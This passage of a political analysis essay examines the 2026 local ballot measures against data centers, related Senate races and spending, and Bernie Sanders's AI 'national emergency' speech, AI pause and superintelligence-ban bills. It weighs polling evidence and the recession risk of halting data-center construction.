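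Neither Labow's summary nor Annenberg's gives results for union households. Annenberg's survey did find job worries in both parties, with 32% of employed Republicans afraid of losing their job or some of their hours because of AI, compared with 50% of Democrats. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down his interstate all day and night.

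### The November ballot measures

On November 3, voters decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers, and the side that wanted limits won 40, according to Ballotpedia's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to review certain developments, including data centers. All six local votes earlier in the year had also gone against data centers, bringing the total to 46 out of 47.

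Giella wrote that voters had helped pass 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers, but some of the 46 were pro-data-center measures that voters rejected. The table shows the 40 results from November 3.

| Result on November 3 | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Passed a full ban | 5 | Stops all data centers |
| Passed a partial ban | 12 | Stops large ones, or all with narrow exceptions |
| Passed a moratorium | 3 | Stops development for six months |
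| Passed zoning rules | 2 | Limits data centers to suitably zoned land |
| Required voter approval | 2 | Gives residents a vote on certain large projects |
| Required financial guarantees | 1 | Applies to developers seeking certain tax incentives |
| Passed an advisory measure against data centers | 2 | Not binding |
| Rejected an advisory measure for data centers | 7 | Not binding |
| Refused to open land to data centers | 5 | Keeps them off particular sites |
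| Rejected terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Affects one project in Ashville, Ohio |

The total exaggerates how far opposition had spread. Nine of the 40 results were not binding, including all seven in Illinois. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, and four of those were about separate pieces of land in one town, Wilmington. Places where nobody opposes a data center also rarely vote on one.

Still, 20 of the measures ban or halt at least some construction, and winning 40 out of 41 is very unusual in any election. Some of the bans would stop most of what the AI industry wants to build. Conneaut, Defiance and two other Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, close to the 20-megawatt threshold in Sanders's bill. Three communities in Maine voted for their own moratoriums after the governor vetoed a statewide one.

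Most of the reported reasons were local. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, pointed to anger over utility bills and pollution, and to Black environmental organizers who had fought such projects for years. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, cited electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. Bonatesta's article doesn't identify the campaigners. A union local or an AI-risk group may have helped in some towns, but the reported reasons closely resemble those of the neighbors who filled the Howell Township planning meeting a year earlier.

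### Candidates and money

Data centers also came up in Senate races. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won in Ohio after making them a central part of his campaign and calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". In Michigan, Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has backed proposals similar to Sanders's AI pause and superintelligence ban, according to *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026). El-Sayed matters more than Brown to AI-risk advocates, because a senator can attack data centers over electricity bills without wanting to slow AI.

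The Democrats' victory was not a mandate on AI either. In AP-NORC's poll just before the election, only 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party would do a good job.

The industry had far more money than its critics. In his spring op-ed in The Wall Street Journal, Sanders said the industry had spent more than $185 million to prevent regulation. FLI planned to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign, less than a twentieth of that amount. These figures don't cover all the spending on either side, and Sanders had a reason to choose a large number for the industry. But money appears to have made little difference in the local votes, where people could judge a proposed data center for themselves. Money may matter more in Congress, where the bills are complicated and few voters follow them.

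Democrats also gained control of more state legislatures and will hold at least 50 of the 99 legislative chambers. They took the Pennsylvania Senate and the Texas House from the Republicans. These gains may help data-center regulation, but Democrats are also more likely to listen to construction unions, as they did in Maine and Colorado.

### The "national emergency" speech

On December 2 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. His statement had no legal effect because only the president can declare one, as Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. The Senate held no vote, and the superintelligence bill had been in the Commerce Committee since September.

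Sanders's main argument had shifted from jobs to human survival, though he still warned of "the possible loss of many millions of jobs". He said he was "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than people, and he quoted both scientists and industry leaders. One of those leaders, Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang, had written that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits.

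Some of Sanders's evidence was weaker. He suggested that recent outages, which disrupted banks, air travel and email, might be the beginning of "catastrophic breakdowns" in the country's infrastructure. The Trump administration denied that the outages were major coordinated cyberattacks. Investigators have not established the cause, so the outages are evidence that these systems are fragile, but not that AI was responsible.

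Sanders also told senators that the 46 local votes sent "an unmistakable message". He was asking for an AI pause and a ban on superintelligence, but the votes in Defiance and Wilmington were on neither. Gallup's findings make it look doubtful that the local votes showed support for those measures. Among people concerned about data centers in their area, 50% mentioned the drain on resources such as water and energy, and only 14% gave negative views of AI itself as their main concern (RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*).

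Annenberg's two surveys also suggest that fear of AI did not cause the rise in opposition to data centers. Between spring and summer, opposition to nearby data centers rose by 12 points, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change within the margin of error. If fear of AI had been the cause, demand for regulation should have risen too.

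The best argument on Sanders's side comes from Milltown's poll. Only 8% of people who opposed data centers said they knew of one near their home, which might mean they were really objecting to AI. But a data center may raise electricity prices across a whole region, even for people who live far from it, and 67% of voters in the poll worried about higher energy bills.

Local bans and the September pause also restrict different things. A resident who votes for a local ban because of noise would be satisfied if the developer moved to another county, even if it trained a more dangerous model there. The September pause would still let a company build a data center next door to that resident and use it to run existing models. The finding that 64% of adults think AI is moving too fast would have been better evidence of support for Sanders's bill than the ballot measures were.

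### The recession question

Sanders told the Senate that he might be wrong about the danger but would "rather be safe than sorry". How strong that argument is depends partly on what people would have to give up to be safe.

On the podcast The Diary of a CEO, an interviewer asked Bernie Sanders whether he knew that stopping all AI data centers tomorrow would put the US economy into an immediate recession. Sanders answered that "maybe they should have thought about that" before investing so heavily in a technology that its own leaders call dangerous, and added, "Reap what you sow." *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers* (Tangermann, 2026) reports the exchange under a headline saying that he wants a halt even if it causes a "brutal recession". Sanders didn't quite say that, but he didn't dispute the interviewer's premise or offer to soften the halt.

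The construction work alone is too small to cause a recession. In April, spending on it was at an annual rate of about $50 billion, less than 0.2% of an economy of more than $30 trillion. The greater danger is that a halt would also cut spending on chips and other equipment and frighten investors. Tangermann notes that when Nvidia's shares plunged in November during a scandal over its chief executive, the rest of the stock market fell.

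Gary Gensler, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, expects the boom to end in a downturn even without a halt, and thinks only its severity is uncertain. If he is right, a halt might bring a recession forward rather than cause one. Congress would still be to blame for the timing, and workers who lost their jobs would have little reason to care that a recession was coming eventually.

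"Reap what you sow" is a poor answer for a campaign that needs unions. The executives who made the investments could live comfortably through a recession, but an apprentice electrician or a warehouse worker with no savings could not. Sanders has spent decades fighting to better protect people like them, and he could have promised to pay workers through any halt. The March bill would protect workers from being displaced by AI, but it would not pay those who lose work because of the halt.

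### The bills in the next Congress

Sanders plans to reintroduce the pause and the superintelligence ban after the new Congress meets in January. Curi's report on his 2027 plans doesn't mention the data-center bill, though the podcast suggests he hasn't given up on that halt.

The Democratic majorities will help Sanders get attention, because the party will decide which bills reach a vote and which executives have to testify. Passing a law will be much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump opposes slowing AI because he fears China would gain an advantage. Even if every Democrat supported the ban, Sanders would need many Republicans to pass it, and more to override a veto. Some Democrats don't support it, as the party's possible presidential candidates showed in August.

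Sanders is due to return as chair of the HELP Committee, which will let him hold hearings. The job won't give him control over his data-center bill or his superintelligence bill, which both went to the Commerce Committee. But HELP also oversees labor issues, and he could call a union president and an AI-safety researcher to testify together. In April he had invited them to separate events.
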